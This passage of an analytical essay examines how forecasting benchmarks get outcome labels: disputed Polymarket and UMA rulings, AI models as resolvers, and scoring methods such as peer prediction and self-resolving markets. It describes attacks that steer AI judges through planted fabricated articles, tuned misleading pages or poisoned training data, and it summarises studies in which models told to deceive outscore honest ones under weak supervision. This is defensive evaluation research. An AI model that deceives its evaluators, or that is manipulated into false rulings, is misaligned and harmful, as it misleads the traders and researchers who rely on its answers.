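However, the overall dispute rate is a poor guide to how many such labels a benchmark will contain. Researchers who want to test a model's understanding of the world tend to choose questions about politics, war and diplomacy over five-minute Bitcoin prices. All the disputed cases above come from those subjects, except MicroStrategy and the crypto token. Excluding every disputed market would remove the known failures, but also many hard questions that were resolved correctly, and it would keep the false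 answers that nobody challenged.

Market prices can distort scores before a market resolves. ForecastBench scores forecasts on open questions against the crowd's latest forecast, which on Polymarket is the price. People can keep trading while UMA token holders vote on a disputed outcome, so the price then mostly reflects how traders expect them to rule. A 9% forecast for the minerals deal on 24 March matched the market price that day, but it would have scored badly against the next day's price, although nothing had happened in Ukraine.

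Clarifications can also distort a model's grade, in a way that is easier to overlook. A researcher who downloads the MicroStrategy question after it closes gets both the original rule and the clarification that nobody had confirmed a sale in time. A model that reads both can work out the recorded outcome without forecasting. Removing the clarification leaves the model answering a different question from the one it will be graded on. If it correctly predicts a sale in the last week of May, a recorded "no" will count against it.

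Jia and colleagues propose using Polymarket's trading histories and outcomes as a machine-learning benchmark in which a model predicts early how a market will resolve. For that task, every label is correct by definition, including "yes" for the minerals deal. But a developer who used the same labels to train a model to forecast world events would reward it for the false prediction that Ukraine agreed to the deal in March 2025.

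## Can AI models resolve the questions?

Some of UMA's voters have bets on the disputes they judge, and others seem not to read the contracts closely. An AI model has no bets and can read a long contract in seconds. Several researchers and companies have therefore suggested that models should rule on outcomes, leaving people only the appeals or the hard cases.

### Choosing the judge before betting opens

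In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes that whoever creates a contract should also choose the AI model that judges it. The creator would name an exact version of the model and write its prompt, and a blockchain would record both before betting opens. Traders who disliked the arrangement could stay away. At the deadline, the model would run with that prompt, search the sources it was allowed to use, and decide who gets paid. Nobody could add a note like the one that changed Polymarket's MicroStrategy contract after the company had disclosed its sale.

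Hall lists several weaknesses. Models misread articles, invent facts and apply criteria inconsistently. Somebody could plant a story in a source named in the prompt, especially a small one, or try to corrupt a model's training data long in advance. And if every contract used a different model and prompt, traders would find it hard to compare markets. Hall thinks traders can tolerate a model's mistakes as long as they are predictable. That doesn't help an evaluator, because if a model predictably treats a draft agreement as a signed deal, traders can adjust their prices but the dataset will still contain a false label.

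Fixing the judge in advance also creates some problems. An attacker could try out misleading pages on the exact model and prompt until one worked. AI companies also retire old models, so the judge for a contract on an election in 2028 might no longer be available when it's needed. A fixed judge also can't correct a bad rule. Hall describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which depended on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An AI judge instructed to read that website would have ruled against them too.

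a16z crypto is part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and Hall advises blockchain projects. The article is frank about the weaknesses, but it offers no measurements of how well the judges would do.

### How often are AI resolvers right?

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models on 1,189 KalshiBench questions that had closed since May 2025. For each question, all three received the same search results, up to ten sources, and had to answer yes or no and state their confidence. Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. (The third is GPT-5 nano in Kota's text and GPT-4o in the tables.)

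| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| Always answering no | 59.0% |
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

Weighted voting got only 12 more questions right than the best single model. If three models were each right about 82% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority of them would be right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always failed on the same questions. All three were wrong together on 114 questions, compared with the roughly 7 expected if their errors were independent.

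Kota blames the poor result after discussion on confident models talking others out of correct answers. But only 88 answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two correct answers can't account for a fall of about seven percentage points. The models were already doing worse before they saw each other's reasoning. When all three agreed in that first round, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% in the experiment without discussion, although the two procedures should have been identical up to that point. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether discussion helps.

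The models were most accurate when all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median. This happened on 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and they were right on 97.87% of these, with 12 errors. When they agreed with lower confidence, they were right 75.42% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority was right 57.82% of the time. A resolver could settle the first group automatically and send the other 626 questions to people. Reviewing those would take about 136 hours at the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch's expert needed.

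An evaluator who kept only the automatic rulings would get a dataset with fewer errors but easier questions. The models disagreed on 24% of the politics questions and 13% of the sports questions. Weighted voting was right on 93% of sports questions, 79% of politics questions and 58% of questions about companies. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a similar test of a single model on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Kota reports that the model was 99.7% accurate on sports and 84.3% accurate on politics, but notes that each of those markets had traded over $100,000 and so had plenty of press coverage. Kota also notes that the model might have known some outcomes from its training.

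Many of the failures came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 index would pass a certain level in 2025. The models answered no because the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and none reported that the index had passed that level. Kota suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, much as UMA's experimental bot can answer "too early".

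Better models with their own search tools should avoid many of these failures. FutureSearch's agents, which used newer models and questions filtered for being easy to resolve, had an estimated error rate of 4.9%. It is less clear that newer models make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

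n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For these three, the answer is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Wrong reference labels could cause some of that correlation. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges are each right 96% of the time, with independent errors. On the mislabeled items, all three will usually give the right answer and be marked wrong together. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation for a panel of older, weaker models, but those models made so many errors that a few bad labels would matter much less. Similarly, Kalshi may have wrongly resolved some of the 114 questions on which Kota's models were marked wrong together.

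### Agreement with UMA

This problem is worse when the answer key comes from disputed votes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had since resolved. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, on 232 markets (89.58%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 88.03%, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, on 71.43%.

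Wen and colleagues treat UMA's ruling as the truth. Suppose UMA was wrong in 26 of the 259 yes-or-no markets. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27. If those 27 include all of UMA's mistakes, DeepSeek was right in 258 markets, or 99.6%. If they include none, it repeated all 26 mistakes, added 27 of its own, and was right in only 206, or 80%. The agreement rate is 89.58% in both cases. A model that copied UMA every time would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time. A model that read the news correctly would lose a point on a market like the one on Ukraine's minerals, where UMA ruled that a deal existed a month before anyone signed it.

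The models may also have seen the answers. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing stopped the search tool from returning later pages, and disputed markets attract articles about how they ended. The models' consistency is also weak evidence that they were right. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets, but it could have misread a contract the same way each time.

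A better test would have independent experts, who don't know how UMA voted, resolve a random sample of these disputes. The cases where the model and UMA disagree would be the most informative, but the experts would also need to check some where the two agree, to find mistakes that both made.

In the same study, Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict, from the text of the rules alone, which markets would be disputed. On a set with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events rather than wording, but the models may just be bad at spotting the wording that causes disputes.

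### How many votes should it take to overrule an AI?

Even a resolver that is wrong 5% of the time needs a way to correct its mistakes. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post by Gensyn, which is developing an oracle, proposes that an AI answer first and that token holders be able to overturn its answer by vote. This design requires choosing how large a majority they need.

Let e be the AI's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. Suppose an attacker wants a false outcome and everybody else votes for the truth.

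- If the AI is right, which has probability 1 − e, the attacker has to overturn its answer and needs α of the votes.
- If the AI is wrong, which has probability e, the attacker only has to stop the others from overturning its answer. That takes slightly more than 1 − α of the votes.

An attack is easier the fewer votes it needs, so Gensyn scores the ease of overturning a right answer as 1 − α and the ease of protecting a wrong one as α. It multiplies each by the probability that the opportunity arises and takes the larger result as the system's vulnerability:

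V = max{(1 − e)(1 − α), eα}.

Raising α makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so V is lowest where they are equal. Setting (1 − e)(1 − α) = eα gives α = 1 − e, and V is then e(1 − e).

If bettors can control the first answer, as they might when anyone can propose one, the designer has to prepare for any error rate e between 0 and 1. The worst-case vulnerability is then the larger of α and 1 − α, and a simple majority minimizes it at 1/2. If the first answer instead comes from an AI that bettors can't influence and that errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95%, and the vulnerability falls to 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%.

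This 4.75% isn't the chance of a false outcome. The table shows how often an attacker could get one if the AI is wrong on 5% of questions:

| Attacker's share of votes | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Never | Never |
| 10% | Never | On the 5% of questions that the AI gets wrong |
| 60% | On every question | On the 5% of questions that the AI gets wrong |
| 96% | On every question | On every question |

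The high threshold limits the damage that a very large holder can do, but it gives small holders a new power to protect a wrong AI answer. With about 19.8 million UMA tokens staked, at $0.33 each, 95% of the votes would be worth about $6.2 million, and 5% only about $330,000. Nine holders controlled half of UMA's votes during the dispute over peace with Iran, an average of about 5.6% each, and a holder with that share could have protected a wrong answer alone.

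A wrong answer might also survive without an attacker. The derivation assumes that everyone except the attacker recognises the truth and votes for it, but far more than 5% of honest voters would disagree with the rest on a question like whether Zelensky wore a suit.

Gensyn suggests lowering the share of votes needed to overrule the AI when it is less confident, provided that its stated confidence is accurate. Based on Kota's results, voters might need about 98% to overrule three models that agree with high confidence, about 75% when the models agree with low confidence, and 58% when they split. Protecting a wrong answer in a split case would then take 42% of the votes instead of 5%.

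All of this depends on e staying the same when money is at stake. Gensyn calls an AI's report "credibly neutral" if, given the true outcome and the state of the world, it doesn't depend on who has bet what. Fixing the model and prompt in advance keeps bettors from changing the AI, but the state of the world includes the web pages it reads, and bettors can change those. A bettor could determine the AI's answer by forging an article, and the report would still meet the definition. Gensyn acknowledges the problem of corrupted sources but leaves it to a later post.

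If planted evidence makes the AI wrong with probability f on the questions attackers choose, the 95% threshold has a vulnerability of 0.95f once f exceeds 5%. A simple majority has a vulnerability of (1 − f)/2 while f is below one half. The two are equal when f is about 34%. Above that, a simple majority would be safer, because the 95% threshold, which is meant to protect the AI's right answers, does more to protect its wrong ones.

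### Planted evidence

Experiments suggest that f could easily exceed 34%. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how fabricated news affects AI forecasts on 500 ForecastBench questions. Among forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the outcome the fabricated news supported, one article per question moved 56% across the line, and five articles moved 74%. It made no difference whether the article's label named a major news agency or an obscure website.

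The fabrication did not cause all of this. Running the forecaster again moved 12% of forecasts across the line, and five balanced articles moved 30% upward. One false article shifted forecasts by only 13 percentage points on average. The forecasters used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and even without an attack they scored worse than someone who answered every question with the overall share of yeses. Lu and Zhang suggest that false articles may sway larger models less.

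Fabricated evidence can mislead stronger systems too. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), the AIA forecasting agent gave an invented event as the reason for 77% of its forecasts, and Grok did so for 80%. The model tested couldn't tell a fabrication from genuine new reporting when shown an article alone, because it had no information about events after its training ended. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested whether models can recognise false claims, a task closer to resolving questions. GPT-5 recognised 95% of the hardest false claims without fabricated evidence, 39% after one round of it and 25% after five.

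Several defences help, but each has limits:

- *Accepting only approved publishers.* In Lu and Zhang's experiment, this stopped articles from unknown websites. It failed when the articles carried an approved publisher's name, because the system trusted the label.
- *Judging each article separately and taking the middle answer.* With one false article, 18% of forecasts crossed the line, not far above the rate from noise alone. With five, 52% did, because the false articles could outnumber the real ones.
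- *Filtering out machine-written text.* A filter caught every false article at first, but missed most of them after a small change in how they were produced.
- *Counting copies as one report.* In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), this cut the share of false claims that one small model accepted from 57% to 9%. When the copies included invented details, the share fell only from 67% to 34%. The model also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and another model 10 points fewer.

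Asking a second model to check the evidence may not be enough either. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents sometimes adopted false conclusions from material that other models had consistently classified as misleading. Resolving forecast questions is harder, since most of them concern recent events that no model could know about from training.

A resolver has one advantage over a forecaster, because it can read reports published after the event. A false report that a candidate won a national election will be contradicted by thousands of genuine ones. But there may be no article saying that a small company didn't sign a contract, or that a minor official didn't resign. A forged report that the event happened would then be the only evidence, and even a resolver that correctly answers no when it finds no reports would have a reason to answer yes.

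The attacker has advantages too. A contract states when the resolver will run, so a false page may need to last only a few hours. If the rules allow just one source, the attacker only has to tamper with that source, as somebody may have done with the weather station in Paris. The contract's wording could also contain the false evidence, and under Hall's proposal the person who writes the contract also writes the prompt. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that when a question assumed something false, Gemini 3 Pro accepted it 20% of the time and GPT-5 64% of the time, then searched for material consistent with it.

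Lu and Zhang recommend sources that can prove who published them, for example with digital signatures. This would prevent a forger from using a news agency's name. It wouldn't help when the finance minister orders the statistics office to report a false price for bread, because the office would sign the false figure. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, argues that AI can help choose sources and detect odd data, but can't remove an oracle's dependence on outside information that nobody can verify.

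### When the resolver and the forecaster share mistakes

A resolver with no money at stake can still be biased towards one of the forecasters it grades. Suppose an AI judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by whether they agree with it. A perfect model agrees on those 80, so it scores 80%. A weaker model from the judge's family makes the same 20 mistakes plus 10 of its own. It agrees with the judge on 90 questions, so it scores 90%, although it answers only 70 correctly.

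In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used leading models as judges, marking other models' answers to multiple-choice tests against the judges' own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. On one test with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

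Forecasting differs from these tests because the forecaster answers before the event, so it can't copy a misreading of news that doesn't exist yet. But the forecaster and the resolver both have to interpret the question. If a model thinks an agreed draft counts as a deal, one copy will give the deal a higher probability and another will later record a yes. Both may also rely on the same outlets or have learned from the same training data to trust an official source that lies.

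In FutureSearch's evaluation, Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver, so its rulings could have favored its own forecasts. This is less of a concern because Gemini's forecasts used research that GPT-5 had gathered, so the forecaster and the resolver didn't start from the same search results, and because a human expert disagreed with only 4 of 100 rulings. But the published comparison doesn't show whether Gemini's forecasts were unusually close to the recorded outcomes on those four questions, and four would be too few to tell whether the rulings favored Gemini.

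Choosing a resolver from another company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of older, smaller ones was 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the amount of independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, but the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that ordinary language models shared errors with models built for grading, and that these errors persisted in each company's more advanced versions.

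The overlap matters more if developers use an AI resolver's rulings to train a forecaster. A proper scoring rule then rewards the forecaster for predicting the resolver's rulings, including the mistaken ones. A forecaster built from the same model as the resolver would have an advantage, because the two would tend to interpret questions the same way. Its scores could keep improving after its predictions of events had stopped improving, and checking the labels with another copy of the same model wouldn't reveal this.

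## Can forecasts be scored without a trusted outcome?

Statistics offices, token holders and AI models can supply false outcomes, so some researchers have tried to score forecasts without an outcome. Their methods compare a forecast with other people's reports, with the same forecaster's answers to related questions, or with evidence that traders submit.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, score a person's report by how well it predicts another person's report. They designed the method for ratings of products and sellers, but it also works for reports about facts.

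Suppose inflation exceeds 10% in one country in ten, and nobody trusts the official figures. Ana and Ben check prices in different cities of the same country. Each check reads "high" 80% of the time if inflation exceeds 10%, and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

Ana's check reads "high". The chance that inflation exceeds 10% therefore rises from 10% to 31%. The chance that Ben's check also reads "high" is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 38%. If the organiser paid them only for agreeing, Ana would say "low", because Ben probably will. Token holders who vote for the answer they expect to win have the same problem.

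Under peer prediction, Ana reports only what her check read, and the organiser works out what that implies about Ben's report. The organiser predicts a 38% chance that Ben will say "high" if Ana says "high", and a 22% chance if she says "low". Ana then gets a Brier score for this prediction, with Ben's report as the outcome. If her check read "high", she believes the chance is 38%, so she does better by telling the truth. Her expected score is 0.237 if she says "high" and 0.265 if she says "low", and lower is better.

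The organiser needs to know how common high inflation is and how accurate the checks are, but not the inflation rate itself. Ana and Ben must also accept those numbers, and each must expect the other to be honest. If Ben always says "low", Ana scores 0.047 for saying "low" and 0.148 for saying "high", whatever her check read. Lower scores are better, so she does best by saying "low" too. Always saying "low" is therefore an equilibrium, as is honest reporting, and it gives both of them a much better score than honesty, which averages about 0.19.

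### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a method that doesn't require the organiser to know those numbers. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

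Imagine asking a large number of people who have each made a price check like Ana's. Those whose checks read "high" predict that 38% will say "high", and the others predict 22%. The answers then earn:

| | Share saying "high" | Score for "high" | Score for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation exceeds 10% | 80% | 0.85 | −1.17 |
| Inflation doesn't exceed 10% | 20% | −0.19 | 0.07 |

Higher scores are better here. Ana thinks there is a 31% chance that the first row applies, so she expects to score 0.13 if she says "high" and −0.31 if she says "low". She should say "high" even though she thinks most people will say "low". Prelec proves in general that truthful answers maximise the expected score, even for people who think they are in a minority.

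The proof requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs. *Collective Revelation* adds that results of this type assume that people's opinions come from independent random events whose probabilities everyone knows. That assumption may be reasonable for preferences between red and white wine, but it is less reasonable for the opinions of people who have all read the same newspaper.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method discourages bluffing. But people know whether they recognise a brand, whereas somebody who believes a false inflation figure can answer truthfully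 and still be wrong.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, has some private evidence, and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
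3. The last few forecasters, a number called k, receive a flat fee.
4. Each of the others earns money for improving on the forecast just before theirs, as measured against the final one.

If the organiser wants to score about 20 people and k is 5, the market should end with a probability of 1/25 after each forecast. Somebody who changes the forecast from q′ to q earns

r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)),

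where r is the final forecast. Putting the true outcome in place of r would give the improvement in the ordinary logarithmic score.

Paying forecasters according to how well they predict the final forecast can reward honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% expects later evidence to change the forecast, but can't predict in which direction. If other people read an honest 40% and add their own evidence, the final forecast will on average be 40%. Stating 40% therefore gives the best expected payment, provided that lying wouldn't change the final forecast too much.

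With only one later forecaster, the first could improve their score a lot by lying. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster's evidence implies a probability of 49%, but different evidence would have implied 99%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing else. If the first forecaster honestly reports 49%, they score about −0.693. If they claim 99%, the second forecaster believes them and reports roughly the same number. The first forecaster then scores about −0.055, because the formula rewards agreement on 99% more than agreement on 49%.

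The solution is to have enough people with independent evidence between each forecaster and the final one. Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, and Ana's evidence implies 40% but could have implied 95%. The people after her believe what she reports, and each makes a separate price check with the same accuracy as before. Her expected payments are:

| Independent checks after Ana's forecast | Ana honestly says 40% | Ana falsely says 95% |
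|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.21 |

With three checks, Ana still profits from lying about 69% of the time. In the other 31% of cases, all three checks read "low", the final forecast falls to about 23%, and Ana loses 1.63, which more than outweighs her likely gains. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a large enough k always makes honesty an equilibrium, and give a formula for k based on how strong or weak people's evidence can be. Because the ending is random, people don't know whether they will be among the last k, who earn the same fee whatever they say. An organiser who has k trusted forecasters could put them at the end instead.

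The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts with the same beliefs, and has evidence that is independent of other people's given the true outcome. Even then, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Everyone could repeat the first forecast, although only the first forecaster would earn anything. If each person were instead scored against someone a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited sums without providing any information. Scoring against a single final forecast prevents this. Srinivasan and colleagues present no experiments, and they say the most important next step is to test the market in practice.

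### Weak models scoring strong ones

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's, without having to decide which answer is right. If the first answer's probability rises from 10% to 20%, the model that wrote the second answer scores ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.69.

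Qiu and colleagues tested peer-prediction scoring on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Most were exam questions with known answers, and the researchers hid these answers from the scoring system and used them only to check its results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to produce the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

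Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could distinguish models told to be honest from copies told to deceive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5–20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and generally became more reliable as the gap grew. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads, which means an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more.

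The results were much worse when the expert was about as strong as the models it scored. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between a response's score and its correctness was 0.19. With one of 7 billion, it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject: the correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasting questions about politics seem closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

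Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This still requires some trusted outcomes, though far fewer than one per question.

### Penalising forecasts that contradict each other

An evaluator can find some mistakes without comparing forecasters. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If it would bet at those odds, an opponent could sell it two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The opponent would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, and so profit by at least 20 cents whoever won. The evaluator can penalise the model without waiting for the election.

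In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a score. The score is the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against a model's answers in a market that uses logarithmic scoring. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. If it gives 89% and 1%, the total is again ten percentage points away from 100%, but the profit is about 0.06 because logarithmic scoring gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

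One study applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built from eight language models. The more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores once the events had resolved. Combining all the checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The best single check, with a correlation of up to 0.92, tested whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second given the first, equalled the stated chance of both. Some checks had little correlation with accuracy, or a negative one. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for simple yes-or-no contradictions was as low as −0.36.

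The link between consistency and accuracy probably exists partly because better models are better at both. It also seems not to hold when a forecaster is built to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues built one that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions, and it became more consistent on the checks they had targeted but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, or by giving a false outcome a 95% chance and the true one 5%.

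Consistency checks are most useful for questions that won't resolve for years, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them on events up to 2028. If a model fails a check, at least one of its answers is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that its answers are right.

### Paying for evidence

In the methods above, people report what they believe but not why. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market that pays for both. (This is a separate paper from the one on AI judges' correlated errors.) A trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from q′ to q earns

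β ln q − β′ ln q′,

where β′ and β are the amounts of money behind the scoring rule before and after the trade. Useful evidence lowers this amount. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and a trader submits price records that lower it from $100 to $90. If the trader leaves the forecast at 50%, the payment is 90 ln 0.5 − 100 ln 0.5, or $6.93, whichever way the market resolves. At a forecast of 95%, the same records would earn only about $2 on average if the forecast is accurate, so evidence pays best when people are most uncertain.

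The market can resolve from an outside source, as usual, or from the evidence that traders submit. In the second case, it closes after a set number of items, and a program calculates what share of them supports each answer. The program then draws the outcome at random, favouring the better-supported answer more strongly when a setting called the temperature is lower. If 70 of 100 items support yes and 30 support no, yes wins 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.

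The random draw limits what people can gain by hiding evidence. A trader with 10 of the 100 items can change the chance of yes by at most 5 percentage points at a temperature of 1, but by up to 50 points at 0.1. A higher temperature therefore protects the market better from a trader who holds a lot of the evidence, but it also makes the outcome less informative. Hossain and colleagues reply that an evaluator can ignore the draw and analyse the evidence directly. I think this is the right way to use such a market for labels, because the draw could produce a false label even when the evidence is overwhelming.

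The main example is a question about which language model is better at some task, where each item of evidence is a test question with its answer. Counting items makes sense there, but it makes less sense for inflation, because a survey of 10,000 prices and a photograph of one shop's price list would each count as one item.

The proofs cover traders who hide evidence, not those who forge it. Hossain and colleagues use an AI judge to reject false, irrelevant and duplicate items. They rule out peer prediction for this because the reviewers might also have bets. Traders can put up money to challenge a decision, but the same judge rules on the challenge after reading the argument against its decision. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure. Kota similarly notes that oracles that use one model inherit all of that model's failure modes.

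### What if everyone has read the same false report?

Suppose inflation really exceeded 10%, but the statistics office published 9.7%, and every forecaster has read the report. A few also have price records that show it is false. The methods treat the two groups differently:

| Method | Somebody who repeats the false figure | Somebody who correctly contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Gains | Loses |
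| Bayesian truth serum | Gains or loses a little | Gains only if such dissent is more common than people predicted |
| Self-resolving market | Gains by moving the forecast towards the false figure | Loses unless later forecasters find similar evidence |
| Consistency checks | No penalty | No penalty |
| Evidence market that resolves from its evidence | Gains if the judge accepts the report | Gains if the judge accepts the price records |

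In the example of Ana and Ben, if Ben copies the office and says "low", Ana's score is about three times worse for saying "high". The same can happen with language models. If most of them have learned the official figure, an answer that repeats it helps the expert predict the others, and an answer with the true figure makes its predictions worse. (If the expert is already certain of the official figure, repeating it earns almost nothing.)

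The truth serum does better when informed dissenters are more common than people predict. Suppose 95% of people repeat the office's answer and predict that only 1% will disagree. The other 5% have seen the price records and correctly predict that 5% will disagree. The dissenters' answer is then about five times as common as people predicted, so it scores 1.53, while the official answer scores −0.04. But if everybody had predicted 10% dissent, the dissenters would score −0.69. The formula also rewards believers in a conspiracy theory in the same way as people with price records, if the theory is more popular than predicted. If nobody has evidence against the report, everyone gives the false answer, predicts that everyone else will too, and scores zero.

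In a self-resolving market, suppose the report has brought the forecast down to 10%. Ana, who has price records, raises it to 60%. The next forecaster trusts the office and returns it to 10%, where it stays. Ana loses 0.55, and the forecaster who reversed her correction gains 0.55. If later forecasters had made their own price checks, the final forecast might have stayed high, and Ana would have gained. Forecasters could also count the report more than once. Suppose the report justifies moving from even odds to 4 to 1 against high inflation. If ten forecasters each treat it as new evidence, the odds become more than a million to one against.

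Consistency checks alone don't favor a low or a high inflation forecast, since a 5% chance of high inflation is as coherent as a 95% chance. But they can reveal when a model's forecast contradicts its other estimates. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that supermarket prices rose by 20%, and a 90% chance that inflation exceeded 10% if they did. It should then give inflation above 10% at least an 85% chance. If it instead repeats the official claim that inflation was low and gives 5%, an opponent could profit by betting on the contradiction. Such questions would help an evaluator find models that defer to an official source against their own evidence, but not models that have seen no other evidence.

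An evidence market would at least pay Ana for her price records, but the outcome depends heavily on the judge. If the judge accepts 40 price surveys and 60 articles quoting the statistics office as separate evidence, the market resolves to the false answer 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. If the judge recognises the articles as copies of one report, the surveys easily outweigh them. A judge that trusts statistics offices could reject the surveys as wrong. If the market resolves from the official figure, Ana can still earn money for her evidence but would lose money by betting on what it shows.

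### Collusion and common training data

Colluders know the truth and agree to say something else, unlike people trying to be accurate who are misled by a false report. In the self-resolving market, a group that controls the final forecast can make everyone's payments depend on a false answer. The total payment for changing the forecast is capped at ln 2, or about 0.69 units, if the forecast starts at 50%, so the group can't drain the organiser's funds. But someone with a larger bet elsewhere on the same outcome might not care about the payment at all.

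Deceptive models can outscore honest ones without agreeing to cooperate. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, four copies of a model answered questions, with some told to deceive, and an expert model of similar size scored them. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' main proofs concern a single model that starts to deceive while the others stay honest, and they call protection against collusion an open problem.

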